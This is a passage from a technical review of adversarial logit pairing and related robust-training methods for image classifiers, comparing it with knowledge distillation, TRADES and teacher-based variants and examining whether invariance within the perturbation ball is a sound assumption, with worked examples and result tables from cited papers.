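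On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists RobustBench scores from 43.21% for a 2020 fast training method to 70.69% for a 2023 network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the 2023 work ranks fifth on that leaderboard, so the best score is higher than 70.69%. The CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* charts range only from 27% to 64%, perhaps because it leaves out the strongest entries. It also reports that robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, by 4.8 to 7.8 points where it could match them directly.

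Some leading methods still use agreement terms. The 2023 network was trained with the TRADES loss and a large number of extra images generated by a diffusion model. It scores far higher than the original TRADES network, which scored 52.58% under the MultiTargeted attack in 2019. But the newer network is much larger and had far more training images, so the improvement doesn't measure the agreement term's contribution.

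### A 2026 claim for robustness without adversarial training

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea that logit regularisation could replace adversarial training. Its method fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network on partly masked images. When the network misclassifies an image or has very low confidence in its prediction, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then randomises the pixels where the product of pixel value and gradient is largest.

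They also add a penalty on the variance of the logits across classes, which is logit squeezing with any common shift removed. A further term compares the predictions for the masked image with those for a uniform image of the same average brightness. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
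| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| Masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| Masking with logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |

The network had high clean accuracy and 62.71% accuracy under PGD, and training took roughly a third as long as TRADES. APGD-CE maximises the same loss as PGD but searches more carefully, and accuracy under it was 26 points lower. For the TRADES network, the difference was only 0.2 points. A large gap between two searches of the same loss is a typical sign of gradient masking.

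A model's robust accuracy can't exceed its lowest accuracy across the attacks tested. That limit is 36.92% for masking with the logit penalty and 42.27% for TRADES. The method's lowest accuracy was also below that of TRADES on the two other architectures tested, at 14.59% against 32.46% and 21.89% against 28.05%.

Even the 43.29% accuracy under APGD-DLR may be too high. Cross-entropy and the variance penalty together favour equal logits for all the wrong classes. With logits (4, 0, 0), lowering the correct logit from 4 to 2 halves the margin but leaves the DLR loss at −1, so it does not help an attack on this loss. Zhang, Lou and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their networks. They present the method as a test of their theory and say that they did not run the full AutoAttack suite. Square Attack would be a useful check, because its untargeted version uses the plain margin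 and needs no gradient.

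## Logit pairing as distillation between clean and perturbed inputs

Kannan and colleagues likened ALP to distilling knowledge "from the clean domain into the adversarial domain and vice versa". Distillation has its own loss functions and experiments, so we can work out how far the comparison holds. We can also ask which output changes, since training can close the gap between the clean and adversarial outputs by moving either one.

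### Soft targets and temperature

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, trace the usual form to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who divided the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

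A cat picture with logits (4, 1, −1) for cat, dog and truck has probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 at T = 1, and 0.569, 0.269 and 0.163 at T = 4. These soft targets rank dog above truck, whereas a label gives both a target of zero. The student minimises

T² · KL(p_teacher(T) ‖ p_student(T))

often together with cross-entropy on the true labels. The factor T² is needed because a higher temperature otherwise weakens the gradient in proportion to 1/T², as Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, note.

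### Squared distance as the high-temperature limit

Let p be the output probabilities for a clean image, and let Δ be the difference between the perturbed copy's logits and the clean ones. The KL divergence at T = 1 is then exactly

log Σₖ pₖ exp(Δₖ) − Σₖ pₖΔₖ

and for small Δ this is about

½ Δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δ

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The expression is half the variance of Δₖ when class k has probability pₖ. A temperature T divides Δ by T, and the factor T² in the loss cancels this. As T grows, Δ/T becomes small however large Δ is, and every probability approaches 1/K. The loss therefore tends to

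(1/2K) Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ̄)²

where Δ̄ is the average of the Δₖ. This is the squared distance between the two logit vectors, after subtracting the mean from each, divided by 2K. ALP's penalty is thus 2K times the high-temperature distillation loss whenever the two vectors have the same mean.

At ordinary temperature, the KL divergence almost vanishes when the model is confident, while the squared distance depends only on how much the logits change. If the perturbation changes the logits by (−0.1, 0.1, 0), the KL divergence is about 400 times smaller when the clean logits are (8, 0, 0) than when they are all equal, but the squared distance is 0.02 in both cases. The KL divergence also ignores a shift common to all the logits, whereas adding 5 to each of the perturbed copy's three logits can increase the squared distance by 75.

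Kannan and colleagues mention both properties as possible reasons why ALP beat virtual adversarial training (VAT) on MNIST with the KL divergence taken in either direction. A shift common to all logits carries no information about the class, so they suggest that penalising it affects only how training proceeds.

Kim and colleagues compared the two losses in ordinary distillation. They trained students of several sizes on CIFAR-100 using only the outputs of a 28-layer teacher. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, and its first column is for students trained on labels without a teacher.

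| Student (layers, width) | Labels | KL, T = 1 | KL, T = 20 | KL, T → ∞ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2 | 72.68% | 72.90% | 75.15% | 75.51% | 75.54% |
| 16, 4 | 77.28% | 76.93% | 78.84% | 78.61% | 79.03% |
| 28, 2 | 75.12% | 74.88% | 77.28% | 76.86% | 77.28% |
| 28, 4 | 78.88% | 78.01% | 79.72% | 79.61% | 79.79% |
| 40, 6 | 79.11% | 79.69% | 79.82% | 79.80% | 80.25% |

At T = 1, the teacher helped only two of the five students. Kim and colleagues explain that at a low temperature the student mostly learns the teacher's top class, while at a high one it learns to match the whole logit vector. They also found that the students' mean logit drifted away from zero as T rose, and argue that this hinders the matching. The last two columns differ by at most 0.45 points, so the drift seems to have little effect on accuracy.

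When some training labels were wrong, KL at a low temperature worked better than squared distance, because matching the logits closely led to bad training. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) chose between the two empirically, using squared distance for two datasets and KL at T = 1 for a third. The result with wrong labels is a reason for caution with ALP, in which one of the two targets is the output for an image that an attacker has altered.

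### Which copy moves

Suppose the cat picture has clean logits (4, 1, −1) and an attack changes them to (1, 3, 0). Both vectors have the same mean, so none of the difference between them is a common shift. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to each set of logits, using KL(p ‖ q) at T = 1, where p is the clean probabilities and q is the perturbed ones.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
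| Clean probabilities, p | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Perturbed probabilities, q | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Squared distance: gradient on perturbed logits | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared distance: gradient on clean logits | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| KL: gradient on perturbed logits | −0.832 | 0.797 | 0.036 |
| KL: gradient on clean logits | 0.247 | −0.223 | −0.024 |

If the logits could move freely, one gradient descent step on the squared distance, with a learning rate of 0.1, would take the perturbed logits to (1.6, 2.6, −0.2) and the clean ones to (3.4, 1.4, −0.8). This moves the perturbed copy towards "cat", but it also moves the clean image towards "dog", reducing its margin from 3 to 2.

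A stop-gradient can prevent this by treating the clean logits as constants when the gradient is computed. The perturbed logits still take the same step, but the clean ones stay at (4, 1, −1). The squared distance falls from 14 to 8.96 instead of 5.04, so agreement improves more slowly. In a real network, both outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update meant for one will usually also change the other.

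The KL divergence treats the two copies differently. On the perturbed side its gradient is q − p, the gradient of cross-entropy with p as a soft target. With a for the clean logits and b for the perturbed ones, the gradient on clean logit k is

pₖ · [(aₖ − bₖ) − Σⱼ pⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)]

which is the gradient of a squared error weighted by the clean probabilities. A confident clean prediction makes it very small. Raising the clean cat logit from 4 to 8 lowers the KL gradient on that logit from 0.247 to 0.009, while the gradient of the squared distance grows from 6 to 14. KL in this order therefore comes close to holding a confident clean output fixed without a stop-gradient. Reversing the order to KL(q ‖ p) removes this protection, because the clean logits then receive the gradient p − q, which is 0.832 for "cat" in the original example.

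In the forward half of the analogy, the clean input's output serves as a training target for the perturbed copy. Besides the label, this target can convey that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. At T = 1 this extra information hardly changes the update, since cross-entropy with the plain label gives a gradient of (−0.886, 0.844, 0.042) on the perturbed logits, almost the same as KL. Squared distance puts more weight on the similarity, because it is minimised only when the dog logit exceeds the truck logit by exactly 2.

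"And vice versa" describes the pull on the clean image toward a prediction of "dog" that an attacker produced. Cross-entropy on the clean image resists this pull, but its gradient on the cat logit is only −0.054, against 6 from the pairing penalty. Even with λ = 0.01, the penalty would be slightly stronger here. Summers and Dinneen identified this effect when they argued that pairing mainly makes clean predictions less confident.

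### Stopping the gradient in practice

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) split a pairing loss into the same two parts. They call the part that moves the perturbed copy toward the clean one "purification" and the part that moves the clean one toward the perturbed copy "corruption". In most of their experiments, they pair internal features instead of logits.

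They looked for gradient conflict, where the pairing loss and the classification loss push parameters in opposing directions. With ordinary two-way pairing, more than 40% of parameters were in conflict. This is weak evidence of a problem, because two unrelated gradients would disagree in sign on about half of the parameters, and the measured similarity between the gradients was close to zero. Training with each part alone gave better evidence. Corruption alone produced strong conflict with classification, whereas purification alone largely aligned the two gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.68 on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network.

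Removing the conflict with a stop-gradient did not reliably improve the network. In that CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and variance over a minibatch. Xie and Yuille had found that clean and perturbed images have different statistics, and a stop-gradient lets their features diverge further. Combining the stop-gradient with separate normalisation layers for clean images during training raised clean accuracy to 85.51% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.30%.

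They also applied both changes to TRADES. Its pairing term acts on the outputs, so this is the closest of their tests to ALP. All the networks in the table have 18 layers.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| One-way version, separate normalisation | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| The same without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| The same with shared normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

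The one-way version gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. It also differs from TRADES in adding cross-entropy on the perturbed images and reversing the order of the KL divergence, so the second and third rows isolate the effect of the stop-gradient better. Holding the clean output fixed raised accuracy by 3.5 points on clean images and lowered it by 0.4 under attack, as we'd expect if pulling the clean output toward the perturbed one mainly harms clean predictions.

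The gradients of the clean and adversarial classification losses can conflict even without pairing, so a stop-gradient in the pairing term can't prevent it. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports this conflict in experiments that include a linear classifier of handwritten ones and twos.

Separate normalisation also lets one network behave as two different classifiers. In the full feature-based method of Waseda and colleagues, the network's accuracy is 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under a 20-step attack. Switching to the normalisation layers reserved for clean images changes these figures to 92.84% and 1.98%. Although nearly all the parameters are the same, the clean branch behaves like an ordinary, vulnerable classifier, which makes it very close to a separate, naturally trained teacher.

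### Separate teachers

A teacher with its own parameters keeps the corruption away from the student. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu et al., 2021) trains a student to minimise the squared distance between its logits on perturbed images and a naturally trained teacher's logits on the clean images. The student's loss has no label term. The teacher is either trained beforehand and kept fixed, or trained alongside the student on both the labels and the pairing term. In the second version, transfer again runs both ways because the pairing term also moves the teacher's outputs towards the student's, but any damage is to the teacher, which is not used after training.

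The table gives their results under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| ALP | 85.55% | 54.59% | 59.75% | 28.94% |
| Fixed teacher | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| Teacher trained alongside | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |
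| Teacher trained alongside, with ALP | 85.05% | 57.60% | 62.67% | 35.25% |

Both kinds of teacher gave higher accuracy than ALP on clean and attacked images. Adding ALP's two-way penalty within the student raised accuracy under attack by about one point but lowered it on clean images by two to four points. The comparison between the fixed and moving teachers is less informative, because the fixed one was an ensemble of two large networks and the moving one had only 18 layers.

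Cui and colleagues suggest that a natural teacher conveys sensible relations between classes, so that the student may confuse a dog with a cat but not with a truck. They claim that this improves both robustness and clean accuracy, but when robustness is measured with AutoAttack, most of the gain is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a variant without pairing inside the student scored 70.03% on clean images, 13.5 points more than TRADES. Under attack it scored 27.05%, compared with 26.87% for TRADES. Adding the TRADES term to the student raised robust accuracy to 29.34% and lowered clean accuracy to 60.43%. They report no AutoAttack results for ALP.

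Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (2024), combine a frozen natural teacher with ALP's penalty. Their loss is

β · [‖z − v‖² + ‖z' − v‖²] + ‖z − z'‖²

apart from constant factors, where z and z' are the student's clean and perturbed logits and v is the teacher's output for the clean image. The training attack maximises the last term, so unlike ALP's it searches for the largest disagreement. Labels enter only through the teacher.

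The weight β controls a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.4 increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.12% to 87.71% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.90% to 48.97%. At β = 0.2, the network reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES with the same architecture. Here too, the teacher mostly improves accuracy on clean images.

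Among these methods, squared distance seems to have a real but small advantage over KL in robust training on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues measured 57.55% accuracy under PGD with squared distance and 56.10% with KL. Al-Najjar and colleagues found that matching logits at β = 0.2 gave 1.1 points more under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than matching probabilities with KL, but their most robust CIFAR-100 network used KL. *D2R* (2025) uses both losses, on the grounds that KL captures the structure of the distribution and squared error captures the overall deviation.

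The remaining option is to use a robust teacher. Zhu and colleagues (2021) proposed one method that does this, IAD, but Al-Najjar and colleagues estimate that training a robust teacher takes about ten times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Waseda and colleagues collected results for the main designs on a 34-layer network, and the table gives those for CIFAR-10. They ran most of the methods themselves but copied the figures for IAD, and for the fixed natural teacher of Suzuki and colleagues (2023), from the original papers.

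| Design | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no pairing | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| One network, both outputs move (TRADES) | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| One network, clean features held fixed | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| Fixed natural teacher, features matched | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| Natural teacher trained alongside | 88.19% | 52.56% |
| Robust teacher (IAD) | 85.09% | 52.29% |

Under attack, all five designs with an agreement term are four to six points more accurate than plain adversarial training and within 2.4 points of each other. Their clean accuracy varies by 6.6 points, so the direction of transfer and the choice of teacher seem to matter much more for clean accuracy than for robustness. However, the designs differ in many other details, and two of the rows concern features, which Kannan and colleagues had suggested pairing in future work.

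### What the smaller logits carry

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) tested whether a student can gain robustness from a robust teacher's outputs alone, following earlier work by Goldblum and colleagues (2020). They trained students on clean CIFAR-10 images only, to match the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. Under the first two attacks of AutoAttack, accuracy was 41.5% for the teacher, 30.4% for the student and 0% for an ordinarily trained network.

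They then altered the teacher's logits to find out which ones mattered.

| Teacher's logits | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest kept, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| As above, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Keeping the three largest logits of each image preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping seven preserved 99%. The smaller logits therefore matter to robustness, and a loss that neglects them would be a poor choice for this kind of transfer. Seguin and colleagues indeed got better results from matching logits by absolute difference than from matching probabilities.

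The third row is the most surprising. The teacher misclassified about a fifth of its own training images, and correcting those mistakes removed the student's robustness. The teacher's errors evidently contained information about which classes look alike to a robust network. The last row shows that small logits are not enough to make a student robust, since this student's targets had the same values as the robust teacher's, but assigned to different classes.

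Natural teachers succeeded in the work of Cui and colleagues, although their class order gave no robustness here. The two results are compatible because Cui and colleagues' student models saw perturbed copies during training, and Seguin and colleagues' did not. A natural teacher can supply the class relations if the pairs supply the robustness, but when students train on clean images alone, both must come from the teacher.

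Seguin and colleagues also found that logits are more specific to the individual image in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Images with similar logits tended to share colour and shape as well as class. Their networks were trained without a pairing term, which weakens the claim by Kannan and colleagues that adversarial training needs an explicit link to the original image to learn such similarities.

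Robust teachers that trained for too long stayed robust but could no longer pass their robustness on to students, probably because their soft targets had become too confident on the training images. Chen and Lee describe the opposite problem with a natural teacher, whose targets become almost uniform if the temperature is too high. They replaced the labels in a TRADES-like loss with such a teacher's soft targets at a fairly low temperature, and report 55.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network.

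### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016, two years before ALP. They trained a teacher on clean images at a high temperature, trained a student on the teacher's soft targets at the same temperature, and then used the student at T = 1. The method used no perturbed copies, so it had no clean and perturbed pairs to match. Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2017, and Chen and Lee associate it with gradient masking.

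Lowering the temperature from T = 10 back to T = 1 has the same effect as multiplying the logits by ten did in the first cat example. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the cat logit shrinks from 0.295 to about 0.00005. A gradient-based attack may therefore stall, even though the same perturbations still change the prediction.

The student model in Seguin and colleagues' work was also trained only on clean images, but it became fairly robust. Its teacher had been trained on perturbed copies, unlike the teacher in defensive distillation, and soft targets cannot transfer robustness that the teacher lacks.

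### Where the description is exact

When the clean output is held fixed, each logit pairing update is exactly a distillation step in which the teacher is the current network on the clean image and the student is the same network on the perturbed copy. The squared distance between their logits is the high-temperature distillation loss plus a penalty on any shift common to all the logits. The teacher and student share parameters, which is unusual in distillation, unless the teacher is a separate, frozen network.

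ALP as published has no stop-gradient. Its pairing gradient is the sum of two such steps, one in each direction, so "and vice versa" accurately describes the update. The idea that knowledge passes both ways is an analogy. In distillation, a trained teacher has learned something before the student starts, and the student cannot match it by giving the same output for every image. In ALP, the two outputs can match by both being constant, so any useful information in the clean output comes from the labels. The perturbed output is trained on its label too, but where it differs from the clean output, the difference is largely due to the attack, and copying it mainly makes the clean prediction less confident.

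## Whether invariance to the chosen change is the right assumption

Every version of logit pairing, with or without a separate teacher, assumes that both inputs in a pair have the same correct answer. The penalty falls when their logits agree, even if their correct answers differ. Pairing a clean image with its perturbed copy assumes that no change inside the perturbation ball alters the true class. Researchers have tested this by measuring how far apart the classes are and by asking people to label altered images.

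### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. Data are called r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, so that balls of radius r around any two such images do not overlap.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair, training images | Closest pair, test and training |
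|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, once a few duplicated or very noisy images are left out. In SVHN, for example, one image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

Separation guarantees that an accurate and smooth classifier exists, and the proof constructs one. The classifier scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by at most r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than "cat". For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so a perturbation of 0.031 changes each score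 by at most 0.29 and leaves "cat" ahead by more than 1.4.

This classifier needs the distance to every possible image of each class, which no training set supplies. Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary network architectures that reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test images, but only by training on those images. This shows that a network can represent a function that is accurate and robust on these images, but not that training can find such a function from other images. When they trained with TRADES in the normal way, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 48.58% on test images and about 91% on training images.

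The number of examples needed for robustness is one possible obstacle. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies data that a linear classifier can separate with a gap around every point. For a family of such data, the number of examples needed for robustness up to the full separation radius grows with the number of input dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not.

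Separation is also less common outside image datasets. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that eight of 13 datasets were fully separated. The other five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, and one of them could be separated only by removing 32% of its examples.

### Changing the true class inside the ball

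Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter the true class but not the model's prediction, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. For each digit, their algorithm searched the images of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that match to alter the digit within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

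Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were for the same class, and that class was not the original. People labelled the unaltered digits reliably. They all agreed on 98 out of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alterations that changed the human label | 21% | 37% |
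| Handmade alterations that changed the human label | 26% | 88% |
| Ordinary network's agreement with the new labels | 33% | 51% |
| Agreement of a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

The last two rows cover only images whose human label had changed, so the samples are small. The ordinary network was often wrong on them too, but the robust network was wrong on every one at the radius it was trained for.

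Even a correct certificate does not prevent this, because it guarantees the original label even where the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4, measured against the original labels. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its predictions matched the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, they matched the human label only 12% of the time.

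These results are compatible with the measured distances. Two MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. The altered digits lie inside those balls, but they are not in MNIST, whose digits have been centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset collected in that way might not contain them. Pairing therefore won't contradict the dataset's labels, but people may still disagree with the labels it implies for new images.

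A better distance is hard to design. If a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify any new image correctly by comparing it with one known example per class. Designing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original classification task.

It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255, the radius Kannan and colleagues used, can make a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Most perturbations of that size leave a cat looking like a cat, so the assumption seems reasonable for typical ImageNet images but unsafe as a rule for all of them.

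### Are adversarial directions spurious?

According to the 2018 argument for ALP, adversarial perturbations exploit spurious directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the rival explanation that these directions carry real information about the class.

They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from the input. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each input. The small coordinate in the two-weight example is useful because it always identifies the class of a clean input, but it is not robust because a perturbation of 0.2 can reverse its sign.

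Their main experiment had four steps.

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicts "dog". To a person it still looks like a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "dog", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

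The new network classified normal images with good accuracy, although nearly all its training labels looked wrong to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance.

In one version, the true class determined the wrong label, so every cat was labelled "dog" and every dog was labelled as the next class. A network that relied on visible shapes would classify normal cats as dogs, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The trained network still learned to classify normal images, so it must have used the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again found that the networks did better than chance on normal images.

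Crawford and colleagues argue that this explains only some adversarial examples. They call the others "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting parameters and measured how much a perturbation changed the group's average prediction. If the average hardly changed, the perturbation had exploited a peculiarity of the attacked network.

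Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often failed on such bugs under very small perturbations, while larger perturbations mostly altered predictive features. The two kinds of adversarial example also reacted differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to fool the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original class. "Spurious" therefore describes the bugs well, but not the predictive features that most of the stronger perturbations exploit.

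### Predictive but unwanted

A feature can predict the labels even if we don't want a classifier to use it. Datasets are tidier than the tasks they represent, which can create correlations that do not hold elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in a digit, which should be of very little use for telling whether the digit is an 8 but is a fairly good predictor in MNIST.

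This reply supports part of the 2018 argument. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point out that people draw the distinction between robust and non-robust features, since ordinary training doesn't favour ears over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well. The labels don't determine which of the two a classifier should use, so the preference has to come from somewhere else, such as a prior.

But the bright-pixel feature also survives perturbations of 0.4, so a preference for robust features does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues analyse a simplified task in which the true class is the sign of x₁, which equals ±0.5. Another coordinate, x₂, equals ±1 and matches the class in nearly all the collected data but hardly at all outside it. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate on the dataset and withstands perturbations of up to 0.99, but a perturbation just over 0.5 can change the true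 class without changing the classifier's prediction.

Pairing makes this mistake more likely. With the two opposite logits of the earlier example, a margin of 2 requires a weight of 4 on x₁ or a weight of 2 on x₂. For perturbations of 0.2, the pairing penalty is 0.32 if the classifier uses x₁ and 0.08 if it uses x₂. The penalty is lowest for whichever feature varies most between the classes relative to the perturbation, which here is x₂, the wrong feature.

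### The cost in clean accuracy

If pairing and adversarial training suppress predictive features, they should lower accuracy on clean images, and they often do. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy and TRADES with β = 6 gave 84.46%. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were 93.47% and 88.92%, even though the perturbation radius was only 0.005. On MNIST, their larger network lost no clean accuracy.

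Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A 2019 example by Tsipras and colleagues suggests that it can be unavoidable. Suppose one feature is ±1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 100 weaker features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time, but shifting each of them by 0.6 against the label reverses the sign of their means. A classifier that has to withstand this perturbation must rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

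Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap and that its result holds only for perturbations large enough to reverse the weak features. Real image classes do not overlap at the usual perturbation radii, so they blame the training methods for the loss of accuracy. They cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 99.84% accuracy on unperturbed training images but 83.51% on unperturbed test images, a gap of 16 points compared with 6 for ordinary training.

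The gap fits both their explanation and the rival one, because a network prevented from using fragile predictive features can still memorise its training images and then do worse on new ones. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. At least part of the loss therefore comes from how networks learn, though each result comes from a single training run and the attack was short.

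### Matching relative sizes or only the class

Two proposals, from 2025 and 2026, relax ALP's demand that the logits match. The earlier one, in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, answers the objection that clean and perturbed images follow different distributions by matching only the relative sizes of the logits:

(1 − p) · ‖ z/‖z‖ − z'/‖z'‖ ‖²

Here z and z' are the clean and perturbed logits, and the weight 1 − p is small when the network is confident about the clean image. If the clean logits are (5, 2, −1) and the perturbed ones are half as large, ALP's penalty is 7.5 and this penalty is zero. Swapping the dog and truck logits still gives a penalty of 0.6 before weighting. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the normalised distance, so this penalty removes the incentive to shrink them, which may account for much of ALP's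 effect.

The 2026 proposal by Wang and colleagues turns their objection to constant internal representations into a formal aim. For every layer h, perturbation Δ and fraction μ between 0 and 1, they want

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [h(x + Δ) − h(x)]

so that half the perturbation produces half the change. The definition sets no limit on the size of the change. A layer that did not respond to the perturbation at all would satisfy it as well, so it permits what ALP demands without requiring it.

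Their training penalty is closer to pairing than this definition suggests. It takes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, a and b, with perturbed copies a' and b', and compares

f(t · a' + (1 − t) · b') with t · f(a) + (1 − t) · f(b)

When t = 1, this is simply the comparison between a perturbed input and its clean original.

The table gives results for 18-layer networks at ε = 8/255. The first three rows come from the 2025 experiments and the last two from Wang and colleagues, so each method should be compared with the adversarial training result from the same experiments.

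| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2025) | 84.28% | 46.33% | 58.48% | 23.85% |
| With ALP | 79.74% | 46.13% | 57.29% | 23.57% |
| With relative matching | 84.77% | 46.60% | 58.88% | 24.82% |
| Adversarial training (2026) | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Full method of Wang and colleagues | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

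ALP lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gained nothing under AutoAttack. It did better on a larger network, where *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* reports that it gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.7 on clean images.

Relative matching mostly undid the damage and gained 0.3 to 1.0 points over plain adversarial training on each measure. This doesn't confirm the argument about distributions, because the new penalty also weakens the pull on images the model classifies confidently, and that alone could explain the recovery.

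Wang and colleagues also compare their method on CIFAR-100 with the complete 2025 method, which also averages the network's parameters between passes through the data. Their method had higher clean accuracy (58.53% against 56.04%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (25.65% against 26.09%). The two proposals are therefore different compromises more than a resolution of the conflict. Both relax the invariance assumption in a way that the margin condition supports, because logits can change without changing the predicted class.

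### Other pairs, other assumptions

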